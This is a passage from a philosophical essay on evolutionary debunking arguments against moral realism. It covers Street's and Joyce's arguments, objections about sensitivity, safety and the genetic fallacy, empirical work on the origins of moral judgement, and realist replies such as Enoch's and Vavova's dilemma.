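The second premise is essential because being able to add presumably helped our ancestors too, and nobody thinks this makes arithmetic unjustified. Joyce answers that simple sums were useful because they were correct, whereas a false belief in duty would have been as useful as a true one.

To support the final step, Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discover that you hold this belief only because someone once slipped you the pill, you no longer have any grounds for it until you look it up, though Napoleon may still have lost. In an earlier example, John is so paranoid that he would think Sally was out to get him whatever she did, so his conviction is no evidence that she is, even if he happens to be right.

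Street and Joyce would give different advice to someone who believes that killing a brother is wrong. Street would tell her to keep the belief but stop thinking of it as describing a fact independent of all human attitudes. Street considers scepticism about value far-fetched, so she rejects any theory that leads to it. Joyce accepts the scepticism. He thinks the belief is unjustified unless the believer can find other support for it, and that changing her theory of what moral claims are about wouldn't by itself justify it.

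In his 2001 book Joyce went further and argued that moral judgements are probably false. The evolutionary history supports this conclusion only when combined with independent evidence that moral demands are unlikely to exist. Similarly, John's paranoia doesn't show that Sally is harmless unless we also know something else, such as that she is fond of him. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* objects that Joyce's independent evidence is a version of an argument by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that we never need moral facts to explain anything we observe. If Harman's argument can show that moral demands are unlikely to exist, it doesn't need evolutionary evidence to do so.

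In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane raises a different objection to Street's conclusion. If someone tells us about a new species of bird and we then learn he is a pathological liar, we should stop believing what he said, but we have no reason to conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think. Similarly, if evolution discredits anything, it seems to discredit moral beliefs rather than moral realism.

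Street has a reasonable answer. We can easily give up a few beliefs about one bird, and nobody has a plausible theory on which facts about birds depend on our attitudes. Giving up our beliefs about value would mean doubting nearly everything we care about, and there are serious theories on which value does depend on our attitudes. But her conclusion then depends on how good those theories are. Someone who finds them hopeless could accept every earlier step of her argument and agree with Joyce instead.

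### What makes a belief-forming process "off-track"

In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane described the structure that most arguments of this kind share:

- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why a person has a belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process is off-track, meaning that it does not track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the belief is unjustified.

Joyce's pill example fits this pattern exactly, and Street's argument fits it with the added condition that realism is true. Evolution appears only in the causal premise, and philosophers argue the same way about subjects that have little to do with natural selection. Korman's *Debunking arguments* lists colour, free will, religion and time among many others. The harder question is what makes a process off-track, and there are at least three possible answers.

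The process may be *insensitive* to the truth, meaning it would have produced the same belief even if the belief had been false. A thermometer stuck at 20°C is insensitive because it would read 20 even in a freezing room. The process may be *unsafe*, meaning it could easily have produced a false belief. The stuck thermometer is insensitive but still safe if a reliable heating system always keeps the room at 20°C. Or the process's reliability may be *unexplained*. Suppose you own a notebook listing last year's daily temperatures in a distant town, then learn that its author had no contact with the town or its weather records. It would be a huge coincidence if the figures were right, and according to the philosopher Hartry Field, learning this kind of thing about a belief undermines it.

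### Sensitivity and necessary truths

The charge of insensitivity is the most natural reading of Joyce's second premise. The philosopher Michael Ruse illustrated it by imagining two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality. He thought people in both would think and act exactly the same way.

Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, points out that most realists would deny that both worlds are possible, because they think that basic moral truths, which state what makes things right or wrong, are necessary. If it is wrong to cause pain for no reason, it could not have been right, just as seven could not have been even. On the standard way of understanding "if" statements, any claim about what would have happened in an impossible situation is trivially true. So it is trivially true that if the basic moral truths had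 been different, our beliefs would have been different too, and the beliefs count as sensitive.

Beliefs about particular cases are more sensitive to moral truth. If it had not been wrong to shut the rat in the restrainer, something else about the situation would have been different. Perhaps the rat would have enjoyed it, and then people would have judged the experiment differently.

This can look like a trick, especially since it assumes that our basic moral beliefs are true. Clarke-Doane replies that any explanation of why eyesight is reliable similarly assumes that there are cliffs and predators to see. Some debunkers accept this but insist that a good explanation must also not be trivial. Clarke-Doane doubts that they can explain this extra requirement without appealing to sensitivity again.

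Debunkers can also argue that even if the moral truths could not have been different, we can imagine that they were, and evolution would then have given us the same beliefs. But it is too strict to reject a belief because we would still have held it in an imagined situation where it was false. Some philosophers deny that rocks exist and think there are only particles arranged in the shape of rocks. If they had been right, everyone would still have believed in rocks, and nobody thinks this casts doubt on our ordinary beliefs about them.

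### Safety and the hive-bees

Darwin's bees fit more naturally with the charge that moral beliefs are unsafe. Clarke-Doane observes that realists can accept that we would have been wrong if we had believed what the bees believe, since they hold that moral truths don't change with our opinions. To threaten realism, debunkers have to add that we could *easily* have had the bees' opinions.

Debunkers' own evidence suggests that we could not easily have had different central values. Street argues that creatures that thought it good to kill their own offspring would have died out. If so, our ancestors were almost bound to think it bad. If it is necessarily bad, then our belief that it is bad could not easily have been false. The more firmly debunkers claim selection fixed our values, the harder it is for them to argue that we could easily have had others.

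A few core values are only a small part of a moral code, and the rest may be much less secure. People in Los Angeles give intentions far more weight than people on Yasawa do, and a child who moved between the two might easily have grown up with the opposite view. If there is a single truth about how much intentions matter, at least one of these communities is wrong, and neither can be very confident that the mistake is the other's. But this worry comes from differences in upbringing, and it would remain even if natural selection had played no part in morality.

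### Unexplained reliability

Street's talk of coincidence suggests that debunkers should rely on the third meaning of "off-track". Even if moral beliefs are sensitive and safe, we might still want to know why they match truths that played no part in producing them.

This version may undermine too much, because it also threatens belief in mathematical truth. Joyce wrote in 2006 that his argument would be absurd if it also made the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 unjustified. He thought it avoided this problem because nobody can explain why that belief is advantageous without assuming that it is true. For example, someone who saw one lion on the left and another on the right but concluded that there were none would soon be eaten.

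Clarke-Doane replies that facts about things like lions, rather than facts about numbers, explain why it was useful to believe that one plus one is two. If there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two lions to the left or right. Logicians can state this fact without referring to numbers as objects, by expressing "one" and "two" with logical words such as "some", "not" and "the same as". So the truth about numbers themselves isn't needed to explain why the belief was useful, just as moral truth supposedly isn't needed to explain why moral beliefs were. This makes it much harder to doubt moral truth on these grounds without also doubting arithmetic. It doesn't establish moral realism, though, since someone could decide to doubt realism about numbers too.

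Clarke-Doane also suggests that coincidence can't undermine a belief by itself. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) discuss the principle of that name, which holds that information undermines a set of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are sensitive and safe. If the principle is correct, unexplained reliability undermines beliefs only if it also gives us reason to doubt their sensitivity or safety. Clarke-Doane himself calls the principle uncertain.

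Joyce's pill can be adapted to test it. Clarke-Doane objects that the original pill is a poor comparison for evolution, because Napoleon could have won at Waterloo. So suppose the pill instead makes people believe a certain twenty-digit number is prime. If the number is prime, it is necessarily prime, and the belief counts as sensitive. The belief may still be unsafe, because the pill's maker could easily have picked another number. But if he was bound to pick this one because it was tattooed on his arm, for reasons unconnected with primes, then a true belief is safe as well. It still seems unreasonable to keep the belief after learning about the pill, at least until someone has checked the number.

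If that reaction is right, the principle is too strong, and a belief can lose its justification just because nothing connects it to the truth. Natural selection may resemble the maker with the tattoo, since it was bound to give us certain values for evolutionary reasons. Debunkers would still have to explain what connection to the truth a belief needs, and why arithmetical beliefs have it.

### The charge of the genetic fallacy

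A critic may suspect that all these arguments commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene occurred to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. That would be a bad reason to reject the structure, because chemists have since confirmed it in other ways.

Street and Joyce avoid this mistake because they don't argue that moral beliefs are false just because they evolved. They ask whether people still have good reason to hold a belief once they know how it arose, and the answer depends on what other support the belief has. Kekulé could test his idea in a laboratory, and the person who took the Napoleon pill can consult a history book. If moral beliefs have no comparable check, their origin matters a great deal. The critic therefore has to show that there is such a check,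 and Street uses her point about contaminated tools to argue that there isn't.

### The process and the mind it produced

In another objection, Louise Hanson argued in 2017 that if natural selection explains our moral beliefs, it does so in a way that has no bearing on whether they are justified. By analogy, a basketball club's policy of accepting only tall players explains why all its members are tall, but not why any particular member is. Selection might likewise explain why the world contains mostly people who value their children, without explaining why one particular mother values hers.

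Arjomand (2026), in *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, replies that selection is part of what causes each individual to have the moral beliefs she has and not others. This seems right about inherited tendencies because selection, unlike the club, affected which ancestors had children, and so which tendencies later generations could inherit.

Hofmann (2018), in *Evolution and Ethics*, grants that evolution influenced our moral beliefs but argues that debunkers confuse natural selection, which took place over many generations, with the mental process by which a person takes in a situation and forms a moral belief. Only the mental process is reliable or unreliable in the sense that matters for justification. The premise that selection doesn't aim at truth doesn't imply that the minds it produced are bad at finding truth.

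Debunkers could fill the gap by adding the premise that any mental process shaped by its contribution to fitness is unreliable. But eyesight is a counterexample, because it helped animals survive largely by showing them what was there.

The distinction is correct, and it defeats any argument that concludes our moral beliefs are unjustified directly from the premise that selection favors only reproductive success. Street's argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because she agrees that selection made us good at noticing predators and asks for a similar explanation of how noticing moral truths could have helped anyone.

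Hofmann uses praise and blame to explain how evolution could favour minds that recognise moral facts. Suppose that Jones has been hurt in an accident and that Kim ought to help him. If the other members of their group can tell what Kim ought to do, they will think well of her for helping and badly of her for walking past. Good standing in the group brings advantages, so a mind that reliably recognises moral facts will tend to do better. This explanation requires only that members of the group can recognise the facts fairly easily, not that the facts have any causal power of their own.

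But Darwin's intelligent bees could earn the same rewards. If they all thought it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, a bee would win approval by killing hers and lose it by sparing them. Selection would favour bees that were good at working out what their neighbours approved of, whether or not the neighbours were right. Hofmann's explanation links social approval to moral truth only by assuming that the group could already recognise the truth. He accepts that realists still have to explain how people gain access to moral facts, and describes this as an old problem that evolution did not create.

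## Whether moral beliefs really came from natural selection

Darwin's imagined bees are a problem for human morality only if people acquired their moral beliefs in much the same way. Most philosophers who write about debunking have assumed that they did and argued about what follows. Kahane thought it did not matter which evolutionary explanation was true, as long as one of them probably was. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* (2020) objects that this still leaves a good deal to establish. An argument that our moral beliefs are unjustified if selection explains them threatens those beliefs only if selection does explain them.

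### Tendencies, capacity and content

"Morality evolved" can mean at least three things. Selection may have shaped basic evaluative tendencies, such as an urge to protect one's young or to hit back at a thief. It may have produced a special capacity for moral judgement, which lets people think of acts as right or wrong but leaves open which acts those are. Or it may have fixed the content of present moral beliefs, so that a modern belief about adultery is an adaptation.

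Street needs the claim about tendencies. She also needs those tendencies to strongly influence people's finished judgements, which are what realists believe to be true. Joyce needs the claim about a special capacity, and he can accept that culture determines what people condemn. Neither has to say that selection fixed the content of present beliefs.

Philosophers have sometimes attacked the wrong claim. Pölzler (2017), in *Are moral judgements adaptations?*, describes how Jesse Prinz objected to Joyce by pointing out that some societies practise headhunting or slavery while others are nearly egalitarian. This variation is evidence against shared moral content but not against a shared capacity for moral judgement, because people who consider headhunting honourable are making a moral judgement too.

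### Basic tendencies

Continuity with other primates supports the claim about tendencies. Chimpanzees comfort the losers of fights and take revenge on those who steal from them. In several species, touch and oxytocin are involved in both parental care and adult bonds. The ancestors we share with the apes probably had some of these tendencies. The doubts about animals' motives matter less here than they did earlier. Even if a rat frees its cagemate only to end its own discomfort, it dislikes another's distress, and a similar dislike could influence what a creature with language comes to call wrong.

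The step from tendencies to judgements is less secure. The models of kin selection and reciprocity that Street relies on contain no beliefs, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* asks what a judgement would add if the animal already behaved accordingly. Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, points out that Street moves quickly from apes' tendencies to reflective human judgement, although language and better impulse control came in between and may have contributed a great deal to that judgement.

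Moral attitudes also change much faster than genes do. Opinions about slavery, women's position and gay rights have shifted within centuries or even decades. Street can reply that culture shapes tendencies people inherit, just as recipes change within a generation although people inherit their liking for sugar. But nobody could predict a country's cuisine from its people's liking for sugar, and inherited tendencies may be a similarly poor guide to a moral code. The more Street attributes to culture, the weaker her premise that selection had an enormous influence on what people now value.

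### A special capacity for moral judgement

Research on animals gives Joyce little support, because there is hardly any good evidence that other species judge acts that do not affect them. Moral judgement could still be an adaptation. Humans are also the only living apes that habitually walk upright, and selection presumably played a part in that. But biologists can study the origin of upright walking from fossil hips and feet, and they have no such fossils for moral judgement. The case for a special moral capacity therefore depends almost entirely on evidence from people.

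In *Evolution of Morality*, Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon (2010) find no good support for the claim that natural selection produced specifically *moral* judgement. They accept that some components of moral psychology evolved, and that a general capacity to grasp and apply norms probably did too, but they think only the claim about moral judgement would have significant philosophical consequences.

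Joyce suggests that a belief in duty helps people keep cooperating when they are tempted not to. But *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* points out that people are also tempted to stop storing food for the winter, and the thought "I ought to keep gathering" would help there too. Selection might then have favoured a general capacity to think about what one ought to do, with morality as just one of its uses.

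This would be awkward for Joyce, because a history that discredits every thought about what people ought to do or believe would also discredit the thought that they ought to believe what the evidence supports, and his own argument relies on that thought. It is also doubtful that such a general capacity would be useful regardless of whether its judgments were true. Someone who takes falling temperatures as a reason to expect bad weather benefits because they really are a reason to expect it. If they weren't, she would waste effort storing supplies she didn't need.

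Millhouse, Bush and Moss (2016) call this the containment problem: how to debunk morality without debunking all norms. They think debunkers can solve it in several ways, and that the debunking argument requires only some aspects of moral thinking to have evolved, even if moral judgement as a whole did not. This seems right, but debunkers would then have to trace the history of each aspect separately, and their argument would count against many moral beliefs rather than all of them.

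Joyce's best evidence for a distinct moral sense is the distinction between moral wrongs and breaches of convention, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his students found in American children of about three. If children everywhere drew this distinction at the same age, that would suggest an inherited capacity. Later studies made the pattern look much less regular:

- In 1985 Richard Shweder reported that Indians moralised many matters of food, clothing and relations between the sexes that Americans treated as conventional.
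- Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found in 1993 that Brazilians were more likely than Americans to see certain harmless but offensive acts as immoral. Similar differences appeared between richer and poorer people.
- Some studies found that the distinction appears only in the late teens.
- In 2007 Daniel Kelly and colleagues found that people's judgements of whipping and even slavery depended partly on whether an authority allowed them.

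The first two findings are less damaging than they look, because people could share a capacity to moralise but learn from their neighbours where to apply it. The late age is more of a problem for Joyce, because teenagers have had many years to learn the distinction. The 2007 result suggests the distinction is blurred even for serious harm.

Brain imaging has not identified a moral faculty either. In 2011, Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues compared judgements about harmful, dishonest and disgusting acts and found no brain area that was active in all judgements of wrongness and only in those. A specialised moral capacity could still use brain areas that also have other functions. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* suggests that several evolved systems, each specialised for a different part of social life, generate moral intuitions. That would fit the scattered brain activity, but it is closer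 to the premise Street relies on than to the one Joyce relies on.

Isserow adds two objections. The economist Robert Frank proposed in 1988 that emotions such as guilt commit people to cooperation, and if guilt already did this, there was less selection pressure for a new set of moral concepts. The second objection starts from Joyce's view that morality requires language. Language depends on a good deal of cooperation, so our ancestors must have been cooperating for a long time before they could state a duty. Joyce could answer that larger groups needed stronger commitment than guilt alone provided, but he would have to show that they did.

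### The content of present beliefs

The belief that incest is wrong is perhaps the best candidate for a moral belief whose content was determined by natural selection, because children of close relatives have a high risk of serious disorders. Nearly every society bans incest, but societies differ a great deal in which relatives the ban covers and in what circumstances. Many researchers thought the ban was explained by an inherited mechanism that makes children who grow up together sexually averse to each other. In 2009 Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai questioned this after revisiting the Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together.

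If culture shapes so much of even our attitudes to incest, it presumably shapes more of our attitudes to property or revenge. The survey of sixty societies found a common list of concerns, but each society ranked and applied them in its own way. Inherited influences may also have weakened over time. *The evolution of morality and its rollback* (Garvey, 2018) compares Stone Age mental mechanisms to the eyes of cave fish, which disappeared once the fish no longer needed them.

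### Concern for strangers and animals

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* suggests that Street may be supporting her premise with convenient examples, such as duties to one's own children. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, that future generations matter and that eating meat is wrong, yet none of these beliefs has an obvious reproductive advantage. Some beliefs that would spread a man's genes, such as the belief that he may kill his stepchildren, are rare.

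Street allows that culture and reflection can move judgements far from the tendencies they started with. A debunker can also say that equal concern is an evolved response that has spread beyond its original targets. Selection favoured adults who responded to a crying infant, and the infants our ancestors heard were mostly relatives or the children of group members. Today a photograph of a crying child on another continent can produce the same response. This plausibly explains why people feel for a stranger they can see, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why they judge that a stranger they will never see matters just as much.

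In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolved human nature does not prevent "inclusivist" moralities, which extend concern beyond one's own group. Outsiders could bring raids, disease and competition for food, so selection may have favoured people who became hostile to outsiders when they noticed signs of these dangers, rather than people who were always hostile. Some water fleas develop in a similar way, growing a protective helmet only when the water contains chemical traces of predators. Where institutions have made life safer, people can develop a more inclusive morality, but it remains fragile because fear can revive hostility to outsiders.

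On this account, selection explains why inclusion is difficult and when it becomes possible, but not why anyone comes to believe in it, since a secure society could still be indifferent to outsiders. Culture and argument have to explain that belief, and whether they lead people towards moral truth is a further question.

### Huemer's argument from convergence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that over many centuries societies have moved towards liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites estimates that in small prehistoric and tribal societies, 10 to 30 per cent of deaths were killings by other people. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a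 genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but every country has since made slavery illegal.

According to Huemer, a debunker who relies on selection can explain this trend in three ways, all of them bad:

1. Liberal values were always adaptive. Then it is odd that they became common only in the last few centuries.
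2. They were never adaptive. Then selection can explain the illiberal past but not the liberal present, which suits a liberal realist very well.
3. They became adaptive recently. But genes cannot spread that fast, and there is no reason to think that American racists began having fewer children than other people in the 1960s.

Huemer also considers a gene that makes people liberal when they are secure and illiberal when they are not. He objects that aristocrats were secure yet oppressed everyone else, and that our ancestors had too little experience of prosperity for selection to prepare them for it. Buchanan and Powell's account avoids the second objection because it only requires selection to have favoured hostility under threat. The example of the aristocrats is still a good reason to doubt that security alone makes people liberal.

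Culture changes faster than genes, but Huemer thinks that appealing to culture alone doesn't explain why attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage changed in the same direction in many countries, or why the changes fit together. He thinks this happened because people gradually discovered the truth. Similarly, ancient peoples disagreed about how the earth formed, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree because they have learned more about it.

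Jeroen Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the historical record fits antirealism better. He argues more broadly that history can debunk moral beliefs where biology cannot. Larger communities, trade, inherited sympathy and lessons from past disasters might be enough to explain the spread of equal concern. If so, historians need not suppose that anyone grasped an independent moral truth, whether or not natural selection is part of the explanation. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, likewise argues that cultural evolution explains the modern changes people welcome, and that realists cannot account for moral progress.

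Huemer says it would be a great coincidence if slavery, empire and the exclusion of women had each ended for separate economic or political reasons. But these changes may share a cause other than moral truth, since in each case excluded people gained enough power to press their own interests. Countries also did not change their minds independently. In the nineteenth century Britain used its navy and treaties to suppress other countries' slave trade, so agreement on slavery partly reflects British influence. Astronomers influence each other too, but they can also check their beliefs by observing the sky.

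Huemer can fairly answer that power is only part of the explanation. Many British people who campaigned against slavery had nothing to gain from ending it, and he thinks Britain gave up its empire partly because the British had a conscience. A historian can accept that conscience mattered and still ask where it came from. On Huemer's view, it came partly from rational intuition, the faculty he thinks also gives us mathematical knowledge. Convergence therefore supports realism only for someone who already finds it credible that we have such a faculty for morality.

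The historical argument threatens only realists who think that moral truths, or people's grasp of them, help to explain what people believe, and historians would have to make the case belief by belief. The slow pace of moral change is also ambiguous evidence. If people can simply see that all humans deserve equal respect, it is strange that they took thousands of years to notice, but Huemer replies that moral knowledge may be as hard to gain as scientific knowledge was.

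### Reasoning beyond its original use

Realists do not need selection to have favoured a moral sense. People used abilities that selection favoured for other reasons to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* discusses the possibility that people can reason about ethics in the same way, which it calls autonomous moral reflection. In *Tracking the Moral Truth*, Hull argues, like Hofmann, that selection can produce minds that track moral truth even if selection itself does not track it.

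Ayala's theory that morality is a by-product of intelligence would give realists the history they need. Street had already objected to this kind of account, arguing that any capacity that lets us grasp moral truths as a by-product must already have included a basic ability to grasp them, which arose either by a remarkable fluke or because it tracked moral truth. Isserow denies that the capacity has to include any such ability. Foresight, which Ayala traces to toolmaking, could later have become one of several skills that people combine in moral reasoning.

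This explains the origin of reasoning without appeal to a fluke, but debunkers can still ask where moral reasoning gets its premises. A person cannot learn that pain is bad from foresight or consistency. Mathematicians need starting points too, but they agree on most of them and can check many results by counting. Moreover, much of the reasoning that undermined slavery corrected factual errors, such as the belief that some peoples were incapable of governing themselves, and people can correct such errors without special access to moral truth.

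Isserow concludes that the evidence is too thin to show whether the history of our moral beliefs undermines moral knowledge, and that both sides should suspend judgement. That is reasonable for the origin of moral judgement as a whole, but psychologists can at least find out what people are responding to now when they have a particular intuition.

### Trusting some intuitions and not others

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use evolution to discredit only some moral intuitions. Their main example is a pair of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In a 2007 online survey by Marc Hauser and colleagues, 85 per cent of respondents thought it permissible to turn the trolley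 in a case like the first, but only 12 per cent thought it permissible to push the man.

Greene and colleagues looked for the cause in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). In each of two experiments, nine people considered 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. "Personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones such as the side track, and less in areas associated with working memory. People who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. But Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2009 and found that the delay depended on a few dilemmas, such as killing an unpleasant boss, that nearly everyone quickly rejected.

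Greene thinks that fast emotional reactions produce many deontological judgements, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. He thinks slower reasoning produces consequentialist judgements, which consider only results. As Pölzler explains the evolutionary part of this theory, our ancestors could harm each other at close quarters but had few ways to do it indirectly, so people evolved an aversion only to close-quarters harm. Singer concludes that we should disregard this aversion. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only recently. He trusts the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, and thinks it owes less to our evolutionary past.

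The philosopher Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans contribute nothing to this argument. Its crucial premise is that the difference between personal and impersonal harm is morally irrelevant, which brain scans cannot show. Singer and Greene believe this premise because it seems right to them when they think about cases, and their opponents reach their own conclusions in the same way. Evolution also cannot discredit only one side, since concern for others' welfare has an evolutionary history too. Street would add that "five deaths are worse than one" is also a value judgement, and would ask how anyone came to know that it is true.

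Berker is right that brain scans cannot establish the moral premise, but experiments can establish the empirical premise by showing what an intuition responds to. In 2009 Greene and colleagues varied how the man comes to fall from the footbridge.

| How the man falls | Approved |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone beside him opens a trapdoor with a switch | 59% |
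| Someone at a distance opens a trapdoor with a switch | 63% |

Distance had little effect on approval, but muscular force had a large one. Many deontologists say that pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a means of stopping the trolley. He is used in that way in all four versions, yet approval nearly doubled when a switch replaced the push. This does not show that muscular force is morally irrelevant, but people who already think it is have good reason to reconsider their judgments. Similarly, examiners who think handwriting is irrelevant to an essay's quality would have good reason to mark their essays again if they learned that they had given higher marks for neat handwriting.

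## How different theories of moral truth respond

The examiners can mark their essays again because they already know what makes an essay good. If natural selection shaped nearly everything people value, people may have no comparable knowledge of right and wrong. How much that influence would matter depends on what moral claims are about, so supporters of each metaethical theory have something different to explain.

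| Theory | What would make it true that shutting the rat in was wrong | What supporters have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | A fact beyond all natural facts | Why evolved beliefs would match such facts |
| Naturalist realism | A natural fact, such as the rat's suffering | Why that natural fact is the moral one |
| Constructivism | What people's own values imply | What to say about people with terrible values |
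| Expressivism | No fact; calling the claim true is a way of sharing the disapproval | Why moral talk works so much like talk about facts |
| Error theory | Nothing, so the claim is false | Why anyone should go on making moral claims |

### Survival, pain and rights

Non-naturalist realists seem to have the hardest task. Most of them think that moral facts have no effects, so no animal could have detected one. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the challenge is strongest when it requires realists to explain why moral beliefs match moral facts as often as they say, when neither influences the other.

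People usually explain a match between two things by showing that one causes the other or that one consists in the other. Enoch can't use either explanation, but the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) describes another, which philosophers call a third-factor explanation, in which something else accounts for both. For example, two church clocks can strike noon together because the same person set them, even though neither affects the other.

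Enoch's third factor is survival. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. So it is good, other things being equal, to act in ways that promote survival.
3. Selection favoured creatures that acted in those ways, and one efficient way to get a creature to do so is to make it believe that doing so is good.
4. So the beliefs that selection gave us will tend to be true.

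Enoch can accept Street's adaptive link account of why parents came to think they should feed their children. If survival is good, that belief was still true.

Other realists use different moral premises, as Shafer-Landau (2012) explains in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*. Skarsaune relies on the claim that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Erik Wielenberg argues that any creature with certain mental capacities has moral rights. A creature needs those capacities to believe that it has rights, so any creature that believes this is correct. Lutz adds in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* that Wielenberg thinks natural facts *make* moral facts obtain. A woman's mental capacities would then make it true that she has rights and also help cause her belief that she has them.

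These explanations cover less than they may seem to. Wielenberg's explains a belief about rights, but not why people are right to value gratitude, if they are. Enoch's covers more but is less discriminating. Hostility to strangers sometimes promoted survival too, so his second step would imply that such hostility is somewhat good. He can say that other values outweigh it, but then he has to explain how people know about those values. He also accepts that a little luck remains, since what selection favoured happened to be good.

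### Assuming what is in dispute

Street objects that these realists rely on the beliefs that are in question. If selection would have made people think survival is good whether or not it is, the realists cannot use that belief to show that selection led people to the truth.

Shafer-Landau is a realist, but he thinks this objection has real force against anyone still undecided about debunking. He imagines that someone spins you round until you are dizzy and then asks you to point west. You may still believe that west is to your left, but that belief can't restore your confidence in your sense of direction. A familiar landmark could restore it, but morality seems to have no landmark that people can recognise without using their moral judgement.

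A philosopher among Darwin's intelligent bees could argue that the hive's prosperity is good, that selection favoured bees that promoted it, and that bees are therefore roughly right about their duty to kill their brothers. Her argument has the same structure as Enoch's. Enoch can reply that her premise is false and his is true, but she would say the same about him.

A realist can answer that nobody could meet the standard Street sets. Derek Parfit imagined a despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time. They would fail, but that would not be evidence that the clock is wrong. The same is true of the senses, since people can check their eyes against their ears but cannot check all their senses without relying on at least one of them.

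Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, explains the mistake by distinguishing two principles. She rejects the principle that people should give up a belief unless they have independent reason to think it true, which would require us to give up everything we know through the senses, including the theory of evolution. She accepts the principle that people should give up a belief if they have good reason to think it mistaken. A debunker therefore has to provide evidence that moral beliefs are mistaken, not just point out that they lack an independent guarantee.

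This is a good reply to someone who demands that we start without any assumptions, but it does less to show that moral judgement is as well supported as eyesight. A person who assumes that her eyes are roughly reliable can learn how light reaches them from a cliff edge and why animals that failed to see the edge died. The cliff helps explain her belief that it is there. If she assumes instead that pain is bad and follows Skarsaune's reasoning, she gets an explanation of her belief in which the badness of pain plays no part. Her moral assumption therefore gains little support beyond itself, whereas her assumption about sight leads to new evidence that sight is reliable.

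### Vavova's dilemma

In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that the debunker fails whether or not people may use moral assumptions in reply, and she leaves open whether they may.

Selection can produce reliable faculties such as eyesight, so the debunker must also assume that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones. Vavova calls this premise Gap, and nearly everyone accepts it. Having as many babies as possible might be adaptive, for example, but few people think it is a duty. Distrusting people who look different may once have been adaptive, but discriminating against them is wrong.

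These reasons for accepting Gap are themselves moral beliefs, which leads to the dilemma:

- **Suppose we may assume some moral truths.** Then we can tell where selection led us astray and where it did not, and we can use the sound beliefs to correct the others.
- **Suppose we may assume none.** Then, for all we know, morality consists of exactly what is adaptive. We cannot accept Gap, so we have no reason to think that selection misled us.

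One objection is that people can recognise a bad method without knowing the right answer. If someone picks the 19th American president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat, we can tell that the answer is probably wrong without knowing who the 19th president was. In Shafer-Landau's example, we don't need to count the fish in the oceans to reject a man's claim that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000, because his reason is that the American trade deficit was that many dollars.

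Vavova replies that we know enough about drawing names from a hat to say that nothing guides the draw towards the right name. To say that natural selection is likewise not guided towards moral truth, we would need to know something about what morality requires.

That last step is doubtful. We can dismiss the fish figure because we know what kind of fact a fish population is and that trade does not affect it. Non-naturalists also tell us what kind of facts moral facts are, namely facts that do not depend on our attitudes and have no effects. This may be enough to make any match between those facts and our beliefs look like luck, even if we have no idea which acts are wrong. Vavova accepts that someone could argue this way, but says that the argument would no longer be about evolution, since any other cause of our beliefs would raise the same worry, and that it would threaten mathematics too.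 She is right about that, but it does little to help non-naturalists, because the argument could be sound without being about evolution.

Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, offers Street another reply. Street does not have to assert Gap herself, because she can rely on the realist's own belief in it. A realist who accepts Gap has a reason to doubt her moral beliefs, including the ones that led her to accept Gap. If she then drops Gap, she loses that reason for doubt and regains those beliefs, which lead her to accept Gap again. Katzke concludes that realism undermines itself. The only exception is an imaginary Social Darwinist called Gabe, who thinks that whatever is adaptive is right.

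Street may fairly argue from the realist's premises, but the realist holds many beliefs besides Gap. If Street may use the realist's conviction that racial discrimination is wrong to establish Gap, the realist may presumably use the same conviction to correct her evolved distrust of strangers. This returns the argument to the first half of Vavova's dilemma. Katzke needs to explain why evidence for Gap that came from only some of the realist's moral beliefs should cast doubt on all of them at once.

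Vavova says that even if the dilemma succeeds, it only removes a reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, without giving us a reason to think they are true.

### The comparison with mathematics

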